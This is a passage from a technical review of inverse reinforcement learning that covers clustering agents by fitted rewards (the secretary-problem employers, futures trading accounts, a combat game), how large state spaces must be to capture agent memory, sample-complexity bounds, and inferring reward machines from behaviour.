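| 200 | 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.815 |

With four trajectories per agent, no method separates the groups of agents. With 16, Gaussian process IRL separates them well, while the other three methods do little better than chance. One of those three, the projection method, also fits a reward, so fitting a reward is not enough to tell agents apart. The projection method fails because it relies on feature expectations, which are estimated poorly from six steps.

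Gaussian process IRL barely improves after 20 trajectories. This may be because noise made a few agents resemble the other group, or because k-means sometimes settled on a bad division. It is impossible to tell which from an average score.

Qiao and Beling describe these agents differently in two papers. In the January 2013 preprint, they start with two reward functions, add random noise to give each agent its own reward, and have the agent act optimally for that reward. In the version published later that year, they start with two policies and add Gaussian noise to each agent's choice of action, but they don't explain how to add such noise to a choice among five moves. Both papers print the same scores to four decimal places, so at least one description is probably wrong. The result is stronger evidence that reward vectors can identify agents in general if the groups differed only in their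 policies, because groups that differed in their rewards would favour a method that infers rewards.

The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, a table of how often each agent took each action on each square. A method that scores actions separately uses nothing else from the record, so its reward vector can't contain any information about the agent that the table lacks, and fitting can only make that information easier to use. For example, two agents heading for the same corner through different squares have tables with little in common, but a fitted reward can explain both sets of steps by the same destination. It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from this and how much comes from feature expectations ignoring actions.

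Agents can sometimes be told apart without fitting rewards. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that k-means, given the correct number of groups, sorted the raw trajectories of simulated robots perfectly in three tasks where the groups behaved in clearly different ways. It did worse in two tasks where the groups' trajectories overlapped.

### Employers with different rules

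The grid agents followed policies that the MDP could express, at least roughly, but the secretary problem tests the method on agents whose policies the MDP can't express. Qiao and Beling simulated employers who used the cutoff rule, the successive non-candidate rule or the candidate count rule, and added random noise to each employer's h, k or l. They then fitted rewards using the MDP whose state is just the position of the current candidate.

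Every method, including those without a reward, correctly identified which of the three rules each employer used. But all three rules had the same parameter value in this test, and that value affects the length of the search differently in each rule. With a value of 6 and 100 applicants, a cutoff employer has an even chance of having hired someone by the tenth interview. A count-rule employer waits for the seventh candidate, although an average search contains only about five. The length of the search is a strong clue by itself. A stricter test would use parameters that make all three kinds of employer stop at about the same time.

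The harder test was to tell apart employers that used the same rule with different parameter values. For each rule, Qiao and Beling simulated 300 employers, 100 for each of three values, and clustered them. Each pair in the table gives the NMI for feature expectations, then for fitted rewards.

| Searches per employer | Cutoff rule | Successive non-candidate rule | Candidate count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
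| 1 | 0.06 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.39 / 0.69 | 0.29 / 0.72 | 0.18 / 0.50 |
| 41 | 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.57 / 0.92 | 0.45 / 0.65 |
| 81 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| 91 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.65 |

Fitted rewards do better in almost every case, and their advantage is generally largest when there are few searches. They work nearly as well for the successive rule, which no policy of the MDP can express, as for the cutoff rule, which the MDP expresses exactly. An observer can therefore use a model that has no record of history to recognise a history-dependent agent.

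The candidate count rule is the exception. Fitted rewards stop improving at a score of about 0.65, and with 81 searches feature expectations overtake them, 0.67 to 0.66. The parameter values offer a simpler explanation than the missing history. The published paper, which contains the table, doesn't list them, but the January 2013 preprint gives them as 6, 15 and 45. If the published results used the same values, two of the three count-rule groups behaved almost identically. An employer with l = 15 waits for a sixteenth candidate, and fewer than one search in 25,000 contains that many if there are 100 applicants. Even with 1,000 applicants, it is fewer than one in 300. Employers with l = 15 and l = 45 would both nearly always end up with the last applicant, so no method could use their decisions to tell them apart.

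The scores fit this explanation closely. If k-means puts these two groups into one cluster and splits the employers with l = 6 in half to produce the required three clusters, the NMI is 0.65. From 41 searches onwards, all the scores for fitted rewards lie between 0.65 and 0.66. A less even split would raise the score to as much as 0.76 without separating the groups any better, so the late lead of feature expectations may not be evidence of which method is better.

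### A signature that depends on the setting

The secretary results show that a fitted reward can serve as a stable signature. Employers with the same rule get more similar reward vectors when their parameters are similar than when they differ. Distorted rewards still work for telling agents apart, as long as the distortion is the same for everyone in a group.

The vector need not describe the employer's goal, though. Given enough searches, an employer who chose at random with the same acceptance rates as the count rule would get the same vector, so we can't use it to tell which employer is keeping count.

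The acceptance rates also depend on the order of applicants, so an observer who compares employers with different pools could wrongly conclude that the employers follow different rules.

All the agents in these experiments were simulated, and Qiao and Beling conclude that only tests on harder problems, such as those with human decision makers, can validate the method.

### Trading accounts

Beling and Qiao soon applied the method to real data. *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, *Quantitative Finance*, 2015) treats accounts that trade futures on the S&P 500 share index as the agents. The data cover every order, change and cancellation over four weeks.

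The state of their MDP consists of five quantities. Four measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders at different distances from the current price, and the fifth is the trader's own holdings. Each can be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. The trader has 22 possible actions: placing an order in one of ten price ranges, cancelling an order in one of those ranges, buying at the market price, or selling at the market price. The holdings reflect a little of the trader's history, because they result from earlier purchases and sales.

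Yang and colleagues took the ten accounts with the highest trading volume and divided each account's activity into 80 samples of two hours. They fitted a reward to every sample. For each pair of accounts they then trained a classifier on 60 samples per account and tested it on the remaining 20. With Gaussian process IRL, it named the right account 96.5% of the time on average, compared with 60.4% for Ng and Russell's linear method and 50% for guessing. (Their conclusion puts the gap between the two methods at 6%, which doesn't match these figures.)

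The 96.5% probably overestimates how well the method would recognise an account on a new day. Each day's two morning samples overlap by an hour, as do its two afternoon samples. When the samples are divided randomly into 60 for training and 20 for testing, about three-quarters of the test samples share an hour of trading with a training sample from the same account. The linear method had the same advantage and still did badly, so overlap isn't the whole explanation. But the Gaussian process rewards distinguish actions as well as states, and the overlap may help a more detailed vector more. The method also had to choose between only two accounts, which is easier than picking the right one out of ten, or out of the roughly 10,000 in this market.

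Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, reports over 95% accuracy for Gaussian process IRL on real data. It also reports over 90% accuracy for a linear method that distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies in a simulated market. The two tasks differ, but the linear method did poorly on real accounts, which is a reason for caution about results from simulations alone.

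An observer can check an account's identity but not its type of strategy, so Yang and colleagues had no true labels when they clustered the accounts into types. They looked at plots of each account's trading volume and end-of-day holdings and decided by eye which accounts were high-frequency traders. The clusters of Gaussian process rewards matched their judgments, while an existing rule based on volume and holdings differed from them on one account in each of two sets of ten. This is weak evidence for their claim that rewards are more informative and robust than such summary statistics.

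### Strategies in a combat game

True labels are available when the experimenter chooses the strategy. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, simulated 36 matches between two small forces in a combat game. They directed one force to assault in 12 matches, to flank the enemy in 13 and to fall back in 11. They recorded each player's position and health every three seconds and fitted a reward to these records with a version of the projection method. This version replaces a fixed list of features with a measure of how similar two situations are, based on the distances and angles between the forces.

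For each of the 36 matches, a classifier trained on the other 35 tried to identify the strategy. It was correct for 26 matches (72%) using the fitted reward and 22 (61%) using the average behaviour that the reward was fitted to. This difference is too small to settle which description is better, but both did much better than always guessing the most common strategy, which would be right 36% of the time.

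One cluster shows how a reward can reflect circumstances instead of strategy. It contained three flanking matches, two assaults and two retreats, and at first Rucker and colleagues saw no pattern in it. These turned out to be all the matches in which the two forces started very close together. In these matches, players died quickly and the game's AI had little time to carry out any strategy.

### Preferences, consistency and ability

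Two agents with the same preferences can also get different reward vectors if one is more consistent, because greater consistency looks the same as larger rewards. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) separates preferences from consistency by giving each trajectory both a reward class and a temperature class, where temperature measures randomness and corresponds to 1/β. Every reward class can occur with every temperature. The method fixes the scale of the rewards, so a difference in consistency can only appear as a difference in temperature.

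The method alternates between computing the probability that each trajectory belongs to each combination of reward and temperature, and adjusting the rewards, temperatures and class sizes to fit the trajectories weighted by these probabilities. Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine all of these quantities, apart from the order of the classes, if every state is reachable from every other. For two rewards and two temperatures on their grid of 80 squares, the theorem guarantees this for trajectories of at least 639 steps, although shorter ones may be enough.

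Short trajectories remain a problem in their simulations. When each trajectory had ten steps, adding more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to classify individual trajectories, because the observer still had only ten actions from which to classify each one. Qiao and Beling avoided this difficulty because they knew which trajectories came from the same agent and could pool them. The method in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) also often put experts in the wrong group when there were three types, although it found the correct number of groups in every run. Its adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one, was 0.58 with three types and 1 with two.

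Zhu and colleagues applied their method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. The best model had four reward classes and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that flew southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. Within a reward class, birds assigned higher temperatures changed direction more and tended to be further ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues note that this fits earlier research in which leading birds searched for rising air and the others followed. If so, some of what the model treats as randomness is a purposeful response to air currents and other birds, which the model's state does not include. Similarly, an employer who follows a count rule without error could be placed in a high-temperature class.

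In *Beyond Goal Recognition*, Mantik, Dann and colleagues (2025) infer an agent's ability, preferences and beliefs as well as its goal. They list possible agents, train a policy for each, and use Bayes' rule to find which policy best explains the observed actions, rather than fitting a reward to the agent. In one test, the agent wants one of two gems and can reach each by a short path past a monster or by a longer, safe path. A low-ability agent gets past the monster half the time and a high-ability agent about 90% of the time.

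Assuming the wrong ability led the recogniser to favour the wrong goal. When the agent had low ability, a recogniser that assumed high ability gave the wrong gem an average probability of 0.76. A recogniser that considered both abilities gave 0.79 to the correct combination of gem and ability. When the agent had high ability, a recogniser that assumed low ability gave the wrong gem 0.70.

Considering both abilities helped much less in that second case. The correct combination was the most probable of the four, at 0.39, and Mantik and colleagues count this as a success. But adding up the probabilities for each gem gives 0.498 for the right one and 0.502 for the wrong one, so on average the recogniser could not identify the gem the agent wanted.

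In a second environment, where agents gather materials and make tools, the first steps were often misleading. The recogniser mistook low-ability agents for high-ability ones during roughly the first 20 steps, since both begin by collecting the same materials. Agents with a slight preference for one item looked as if they had a strong one until about step 50, because both kinds of agent fetch the preferred item first.

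## How large the state space must become

An observer can make a history-dependent rule expressible by adding the agent's memory to the state. Suppose the agent carries a memory m with finitely many possible values, chooses its action from m and the current state s, and updates m after each step by a fixed rule u. The enlarged state is the pair (s, m). After action a, the next pair has probability

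p(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if m′ = u(m, s, a, s′), and 0 otherwise.

The right-hand side depends on nothing earlier than the current pair, so the pairs are the states of an MDP. The agent's rule assigns each pair an action or a probability distribution over actions, so it is a Markov policy of that MDP.

For an employer who follows the candidate count rule, m is the number of earlier candidates. If the employer rejects a candidate at position 4 when m is 1, the next candidate is at position j with probability 4/(j(j − 1)), as it was without the memory, and m becomes 2. With l = 2, the employer rejects at position 4 if m is 1 and accepts if m is 2 or 3. Position 4 is now a different state for each value of m, so a Markov policy can reject in the first case and accept in the others.

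### Windows, summaries and automata

The simplest memory is a window that holds the last L states. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) use such a window to study animal movement, and make both the policy and the reward depend on it. They call adding history to the state the most common approach to history-dependent decisions. With |S| original states, there are up to |S|^L windows. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out that this growth keeps L small in practice. For mice in a labyrinth with 127 nodes, a window of two gives 16,129 states, and a window of three would give more than two million. Most of these can't occur, because a mouse moves only between neighbouring nodes, but the number that can occur still grows exponentially with L.

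A short window can also leave out earlier events that still affect the agent's decisions. In a simulation by Sheng and colleagues, an agent on a 5-by-5 grid counts how often it has run into a barrier. Each encounter adds 0.15 to the probability that it gives up on its goal, up to a maximum of 0.9. Including this count in the state preserves the effect of earlier encounters. The probability stops rising after six encounters, so the count needs only seven values, from zero to six. With 25 squares and two aims (reaching the goal or giving up), there are at most 350 states.

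The counter is an example of a summary, which keeps only the part of the past that the rule uses. *HIRL* (2016) uses a summary for tasks with k subgoals. It starts with the full history as the state, then compresses it to k bits that record which subgoals the agent has reached. These bits multiply the number of states by up to 2^k. If the agent has to reach the subgoals in a fixed order, only k + 1 of the bit patterns can occur, so ten subgoals need 11 memory values instead of 1,024.

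The memory can also be a finite automaton, which moves between m internal states as it reads events. The enlarged MDP then has at most |S| × m states. A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also outputs rewards. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses this product of environment and automaton to train agents whose reward depends on history. The count rule with l = 4 needs an automaton with five internal states, for zero, one, two, three, and four or more earlier candidates. With 100 applicants, this gives at most 500 enlarged states, of which 391 can occur.

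### The count for 100 applicants

An observer who doesn't know l or k needs a memory that works for all their possible values. The table gives the number of states that can occur. The last column shows this number for 100 applicants, divided by the average number of candidates in a complete search.

| What the state records | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants | Searches for an average of one visit per state |
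|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the current candidate | 100 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Position and number of candidates | 4,951 | 499,501 | 950 |
| Position and previous candidate's position | 4,951 | 499,501 | 950 |
| All three | 161,800 | 166,168,000 | 31,000 |
| Full record of who was a candidate | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁹⁹⁹ | 10²⁹ |

At position 1 there are no earlier candidates, which gives one state. At any later position s, the number of earlier candidates can be anything from 1 to s − 1, because the first applicant is always a candidate. The total is 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 99) = 4,951. The previous candidate's position can also be anything from 1 to s − 1, so tracking it instead of the number of earlier candidates gives the same total.

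The state can also record both the position of the previous candidate and the number of earlier candidates. If the previous candidate was applicant 1, there was exactly one earlier candidate. If it was a later applicant p, there were between 2 and p earlier candidates, which is p − 1 possibilities. Summing over p gives 1 + (s − 1)(s − 2)/2 states at position s, and summing over all 100 positions gives 1 + 99 + 161,700 = 161,800 states.

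In the full record, each of applicants 2 to s − 1 either was a candidate or wasn't, so there are 2^(s−2) possible records at position s. The total over all 100 positions is 1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁸) = 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

A state space that can express all three of Qiao and Beling's rules needs to grow only with the cube of the number of applicants. The successive non-candidate rule requires only the previous candidate's position, and the count rule requires only the count, so the number of states for either rule alone grows with the square. Qiao and Beling describe the state space for all three rules as exponentially larger, which is true if each state stores the full record, because the number of possible records doubles with every additional applicant.

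The number of states depends heavily on the choice of memory. A window of two candidates holds exactly what the successive rule needs, but the count rule with l = 4 needs a window of four, the current candidate and the three before. If the oldest of these is the first applicant, there were only three earlier candidates and the employer rejects; otherwise there were at least four and the employer accepts. This window gives about 3.9 million states, while a counter can implement the same rule with 4,951.

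Only an observer who already knows what the employer keeps track of can make these savings. Suppose an employer rejects candidates at positions 1, 3, 6 and 11 and hires the one at position 30. An observer who knows that this is a count rule can infer from this single search that l is 4. But a cutoff from 12 to 30 would produce the same decisions, and so would a successive rule with k from 5 to 18. An observer who doesn't know the type of rule therefore can't tell from the search which memory to add. Some methods try to learn the memory from the behaviour instead.

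### How thinly the data are spread

A complete search averages 5.2 candidates, so an observer sees about five decisions at most. The last column of the table is optimistic because it assumes that the employer interviews everyone. It also assumes that visits are evenly spread, which they aren't.

For the state that records the previous candidate, we can calculate the spread exactly. Applicant p is a candidate with probability 1/p, nobody between p and s is a candidate with probability p/(s − 1), and applicant s is a candidate with probability 1/s. The product is

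1/(s(s − 1)),

whatever p is. Each of the 37 states at position 38 therefore occurs in one search out of 1,406, and each of the 99 states at position 100 in one out of 9,900.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the probability that at least one state is still unseen after N trajectories. If the agent visits each of |S| states with probability at least p_min per trajectory, that probability is at most |S|(1 − p_min)^N. To bring the bound below 5%, an observer who records only positions needs 757 complete searches, while one who also records the previous candidate needs about 114,000. With the counter, the bound is useless, because the state in which all 100 applicants were candidates has probability 1/100!. An observer can safely ignore that state, but the reward inferred there comes entirely from the prior.

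A more basic problem with using the full history as the state is that an agent can never return to the same state, as *Connections between Relational Event Model and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which models sequences of interactions in groups, notes. Each decision is then evidence about one state only, and any conclusion about other states depends on an assumption that links them. Keeping only a fixed number of recent actions allows states to recur, but the number of possible states still grows exponentially with the number of actions kept.

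### What the sample bounds measure

Several papers analyze how the amount of data IRL needs grows with the number of states. Their results vary widely because they count different kinds of data.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough for n states and k actions. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they prove that at least on the order of n log n samples are necessary. Adding the candidate count to the position raises n from 100 to 4,951, which multiplies the lower bound by about 90 and the upper bound by about 4,300. But both papers assume the agent's optimal policy is known. In the lower bound, the data are used to estimate the transition probabilities. That bound also assumes two actions, a reward that depends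 only on the state, and a clear gap between the best action and the rest.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a harder task, which is to find the whole set of rewards that make the agent's policy optimal. The observer may try any action in any state and see where it leads. If the transition probabilities don't change over time, the expected number of tries in the worst environment is at least

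(1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the largest error allowed in any reward, and δ the allowed probability of failure. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. With 100 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, this is 8.5 million tries for 100 states and 19 billion for 4,951. Trying every action in every state equally often comes close to the bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

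These numbers are a poor guide to how much more data the observer needs when memory is added, because none of the tries is an observation of the agent. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the agent's policy. An enlarged MDP is also far from the worst environment, since the original state moves in the same way whatever the memory contains. Trapasso and colleagues use this fact in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their algorithm learns the environment once and reuses it for every automaton state, so it has to learn on the order of |S||A| + |S||Q| quantities instead of |S||Q||A|, where |Q| is the number of automaton states. In their experiments, it needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the data that competing methods used. The learner must be able to see the automaton's state for this to work. In the secretary problem, the observer already knows the transition probabilities,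 so no tries are needed.

The agent's own decisions are harder to replace, because knowing what an employer does at position 4 after one earlier candidate doesn't reveal what the same employer does there after two. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the number of observed decisions needed to find all the rewards consistent with an agent's behavior grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the agent always does the same thing in the same state, the observer can ask what it would do in any state, and both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Each search record shows about five decisions, in states the observer can't choose.

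Lazzati and colleagues avoid this growth by measuring how much the agent loses under one proposed reward, compared with the best policy, instead of finding all the rewards that fit. In their example, someone always eats a muffin when cake and a bad vegetable soup are also available. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A proposed reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake implies a loss of 0.01, while one that gives the soup 1 and everything else −1 implies a loss of 2. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of trajectories needed to estimate such losses grows with H³d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of states. Without such features, it grows with H³SA/ε².

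*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a similar result for maximum-entropy agents. When the model is correct and each action has only one possible outcome, the squared error in the d reward weights shrinks in proportion to d/n after n trajectories. This measure gives more weight to errors that affect behaviour more strongly. If outcomes are uncertain, as in the secretary problem, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the constant can be larger. The guarantee also holds when the model is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward, which may not be the agent's own.

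An enlarged state space is therefore practical if a few features describe the reward. A separate reward for each action in each of 4,951 states would require 9,902 weights, and the dependence on the number of states would return. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error bounds that depend on the variety of policies the observer considers possible. It measures this variety with covering numbers, which count how many policies are needed so that every policy in the class is close to at least one of them. There are only about 100 different count rules for 100 applicants, which is why a single search could reveal l to an observer who knew that the employer was counting. A model with 4,951 states and two actions, by contrast, allows up to 2⁴⁹⁵¹ deterministic policies.

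### How a habit becomes a goal

Even with unlimited data, adding memory to the state creates another problem, because any rule the enlarged state can express is optimal under some reward. One such reward is 1 for every decision that follows the rule and 0 for every other decision. In the MDP of Qiao and Beling, accepting someone keeps the process in the same state forever, so an employer who follows the rule collects 1 at every step. No policy can collect more, so the rule is optimal. The original states couldn't define this reward for the count rule, because at position 4 the rule sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects.

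If acceptance ends the search, a reward of 1 for each decision that follows the rule can give the agent an incentive to prolong the search. For example, suppose a successive-rule employer with k = 2 and 100 applicants meets a candidate at position 4, and the only earlier candidate was the first applicant. Following the rule earns 1 and ends the search. Rejecting this candidate earns nothing immediately, but following the rule from then on earns more than 1.2 on average, because the search may include several more decisions. A penalty of 1 for departing from the rule, with no reward for following it, removes this incentive.

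This penalty is the simplest case of a general formula. Metelli and colleagues, building on earlier work, show that a reward makes a policy π optimal exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = −A(s, a) × [1 if π never takes a in s, otherwise 0] + V(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where A(s, a) is any penalty that isn't negative and V(s) is any value for each state. (In their setting all of these may also change over time, and there is no discounting.) Choosing V = 0 and A = 1 gives the penalty for breaking the rule. With two actions and a deterministic rule, every state has one free value and one free penalty, which is as many free numbers as there are rewards to infer. The employer's decisions determine only which action carries the penalty.

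Maximum-entropy methods behave the same way. The logarithm of a policy's probabilities is a reward that reproduces the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any amount of data, fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which copies the agent's policy without inferring a reward. If the state space is enlarged to include the agent's memory, the fit can be perfect, but the reward then contains no more information than the copied policy.

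The employer may want only the best applicant and count candidates because counting is easy. Inference on the enlarged state would still return a desire to hire the fifth candidate. A recruiter who relied on this result would help the employer keep count instead of recommending a cutoff of 38, which would raise the chance of getting the best applicant from 21% to 37%. With the original states, the employer seemed oddly careless at some positions and perfectly consistent at others. That pattern was a warning that the model was wrong, and it disappears when the state is enlarged.

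Changing the environment can help tell a goal from a habit. Suppose the employer learns that each applicant after the first now has only a 2.5% chance of being a candidate. An employer who counts to find the best applicant should lower l from 4 to 2, because this raises the chance of success from about 15% to 26%, while one who counts out of habit will stay with 4. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how to choose such changes when demonstrations are hard to obtain. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then selects environments to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

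An employer who stays with l = 4 could still be acting out of habit or could value the rule for its own sake. Both kinds of employer make the same decisions in every environment, so no choice of environments will distinguish them.

### Keeping memory out of the reward

The observer can rule out rewards for obedience by letting the policy use the memory while the reward depends only on the original state and action. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) argues, for a separate reason, that the reward should leave out actions too. Preferences over states alone depend less on the environment in which the observer watched the agent, so they are better suited to predicting what the agent would do elsewhere.

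But under this restriction, the employer still gains nothing by using the count rule, even though the enlarged model allows it. The memory affects neither the reward nor the next original state, so every pair (s, m) has the same best value as s alone. An employer who accepts at position 4 after some histories and rejects after others can therefore be acting optimally only if the two actions tie.

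Lazzati and colleagues describe an extreme case of such a restriction. If the reward must be linear in given features, and no hyperplane at any step of the task separates the features of the actions the agent takes from those of the actions it avoids, then only a reward of zero everywhere fits. Features that ignore the memory make this separation impossible at position 4, where the agent sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects. The count rule with l = 2 avoids the extreme case only because it always rejects at positions 1 and 2, so a nonzero reward can still make accepting there worse than rejecting.

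An observer who doesn't assume exact optimality can measure how far a rule falls short of it. For an employer who wants the best of 100 applicants, the best count rule succeeds 16 percentage points less often than the optimal cutoff, while a good successive rule succeeds only about two points less often. Estimating such a gap doesn't take much data, since after 100 searches the count-rule employer's observed success rate would typically be within four points of the true 21%. Wanting the best applicant is therefore a plausible explanation of the successive rule but a poor one of the count rule, unless something else accounts for the gap.

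The size of the loss can't show that the goal is right, though. In the muffin example, Lazzati and colleagues also consider a reward of 1 for the soup, 0.99 for the muffin and −1 for the cake. Under this reward, the loss is 0.01, the same as when only the muffin and the cake were swapped, even though the reward is badly wrong about both the cake and the soup. If the reward is zero for everything, there is no loss at all. To explain why an employer who wants the best applicant would count candidates, the observer needs a model of how the employer falls short of the optimum, such as a mistaken belief about how often candidates arrive.

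Simple rewards can also be more sensitive to the observer's mistakes. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses an action that leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half and to a bad state otherwise. An observer who believes the probability is slightly below one half, and who allows only rewards for states, has to conclude that the bad state is at least as desirable as the good one. Some reward is then off by at least 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the mistake. If the reward may also depend on actions, small mistakes about the transitions lead to only small changes in the set of rewards that fit.

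Sometimes the memory belongs in the model. In the labyrinth studied by Sheng and colleagues, a mouse could get water from the port at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that walks away just after drinking is responding to the port being empty, which the mouse's location doesn't show. The time since the last drink helps predict what happens next, so a mouse that wants only water has a reason to remember it. An observer can test for this by checking whether the memory improves predictions of the next state or of whether the mouse gets water. In the secretary problem, remembering earlier candidates doesn't improve predictions, because they provide no information about later ones.

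Thirst is harder to classify. It also depends on when the mouse last drank, but it changes how much the mouse wants water, not whether water is available. A reward that depends only on location would leave out thirst, so the mouse's trips to the port would look inconsistent. A reward that depends on the time since the last drink would describe a thirsty mouse correctly, but it would fit equally well if the mouse visited the port on a schedule.

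## Learning the agent's memory from its behaviour

An observer who doesn't know what the agent remembers can first check whether it remembers anything. If the agent's choices in the same state vary with what happened before it got there, that is evidence that it does.

An employer who follows the candidate count rule with l = 2 hires the third candidate. At position 3, this employer accepts a candidate if the second applicant was also one, and rejects otherwise. Each case occurs in one search out of six, so the chance of seeing both is 69% after 10 searches and 95% after 20. One acceptance and one rejection are only weak evidence that the choices depend on the past, because an employer who tossed a coin could produce them too. Suppose the observer has ten decisions at position 3, five after each past, and all follow the rule. If the employer ignored the past, five acceptances and five rejections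 would match the rule this well only once in 252 cases. Collecting ten such decisions takes about 30 searches.

The test assumes that one fixed rule produced all the decisions, because choices can also vary with the past when the data combine records from memoryless employers with different cutoffs.

It is easier to detect that an agent uses memory than to identify what it remembers. The same employer rejects a candidate at position 4 if the previous candidate was the first applicant, and accepts if it was the second or third. An observer who sorts these decisions by the gap since the previous candidate will find that the gap predicts them perfectly, although this employer never considers gaps.

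### How much of the past the record must contain

An average search through 100 applicants has 5.2 candidates, 2.9 of them among the first ten applicants. A record that starts at applicant 11 therefore misses more than half of the events that a count-rule employer tracks.

Such a record can also suggest the wrong kind of memory. Suppose that l is 2 and the record starts at applicant 3. At position 4, the employer always accepts if the third applicant was a candidate whom the employer rejected. If the third applicant wasn't a candidate, the employer accepts half the time, depending on whether the second applicant was one, which the record doesn't show. The observer might conclude that a recent candidate makes this employer more willing to hire and that the remaining variation is random. Missing the beginning is less of a problem with the successive non-candidate rule, because the first candidate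 in the record shows where the current gap began. With a count, the observer still doesn't know how many candidates came before the record.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) ask how long the recorded histories must be if the agent's memory is a reward machine. A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards, and its internal states are called nodes. The current node and event determine the next node and the reward. A labelling function maps each state of the environment to the event it produces.

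In their example, a robot patrols four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid in the order A, B, C, D. The machine moves to its next node whenever the robot enters the next room in that order. The events A, A, A, B, C move the machine from node 0 to node 1, where it stays for two more steps, and then to nodes 2 and 3. The robot knows the node, so its policy depends on both the square and the node. The observer sees the squares and the rooms but not the node or the rewards.

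Shehab and colleagues find the machine by looking for negative examples, which are pairs of histories after which the robot chooses differently on the same square. The two histories must have led to different nodes, because the robot's policy depends only on its square and the current node. They turn each negative example into a logical condition on the unknown table of next nodes. They then use a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, to search for the smallest machine that meets them all. In a second step, they find rewards under which the robot's policy is optimal.

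A follow-up by the same team, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drops the assumption that the observer knows the labelling function. The observer now has only the history policy,

π_h(a | s, τ) = π(a | s, u(τ)),

where τ is the sequence of states leading up to s, and u(τ) is the node that the machine has reached by then. The depth-l restriction of this policy gives the action probabilities only for histories of at most l states. Shehab and colleagues prove that a depth of

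|S| × u_max²

is enough, where |S| is the number of states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes. Any machine that fits all histories up to this depth also fits all longer ones.

The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. Each step has a combination of a state, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned machine, and there are at most |S| × u_max² such combinations. A history longer than this must therefore repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the two repeats leaves the final state and both final nodes unchanged. So if the machines disagree after a long history, they disagree in the same way after a shorter one.

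A six-step record falls far short of the sufficient depth, which is 256 for a patrol with 16 squares and 4 nodes. For an employer with 100 applicants and l = 4, who needs five nodes, the depth is 2,500, although no search has more than 100 positions. The guarantee also assumes exact action probabilities after every history up to that depth. The 2025 paper leaves to future work the effect of estimating these probabilities from a finite sample. The method in the 2026 paper needs less data because the observer can ask for particular trajectories to be extended, but this isn't possible with a record that someone else has already made.

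If the depth is too small, the method can miss the agent's memory completely. An employer with l = 4 rejects the first four candidates in every search. If the recorded histories contain at most three earlier candidates, there are no negative examples, and the smallest machine that fits has a single node. The observer would conclude that this employer has no memory and never hires.

### When more data cannot help

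Longer records help only if the competing explanations make different predictions about them. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study this for environments in which the next observation depends on the past through a finite automaton. In their example, a learner in a T-shaped maze can wait or run. Waiting produces "left" or "right" at random. Running then shows the first observation again under one model of the maze, but produces another random result under the other.

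If all the data come from a learner who always waits, every record has the same probability under both models, so the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds however large the sample. The learner still passes through both memory states in the first model, "left" and "right", so visiting every state isn't enough to identify the model. If the learner ran even once, a result that differed from the first observation would rule out the model with memory, and a result that matched it would double the odds in that model's favour.

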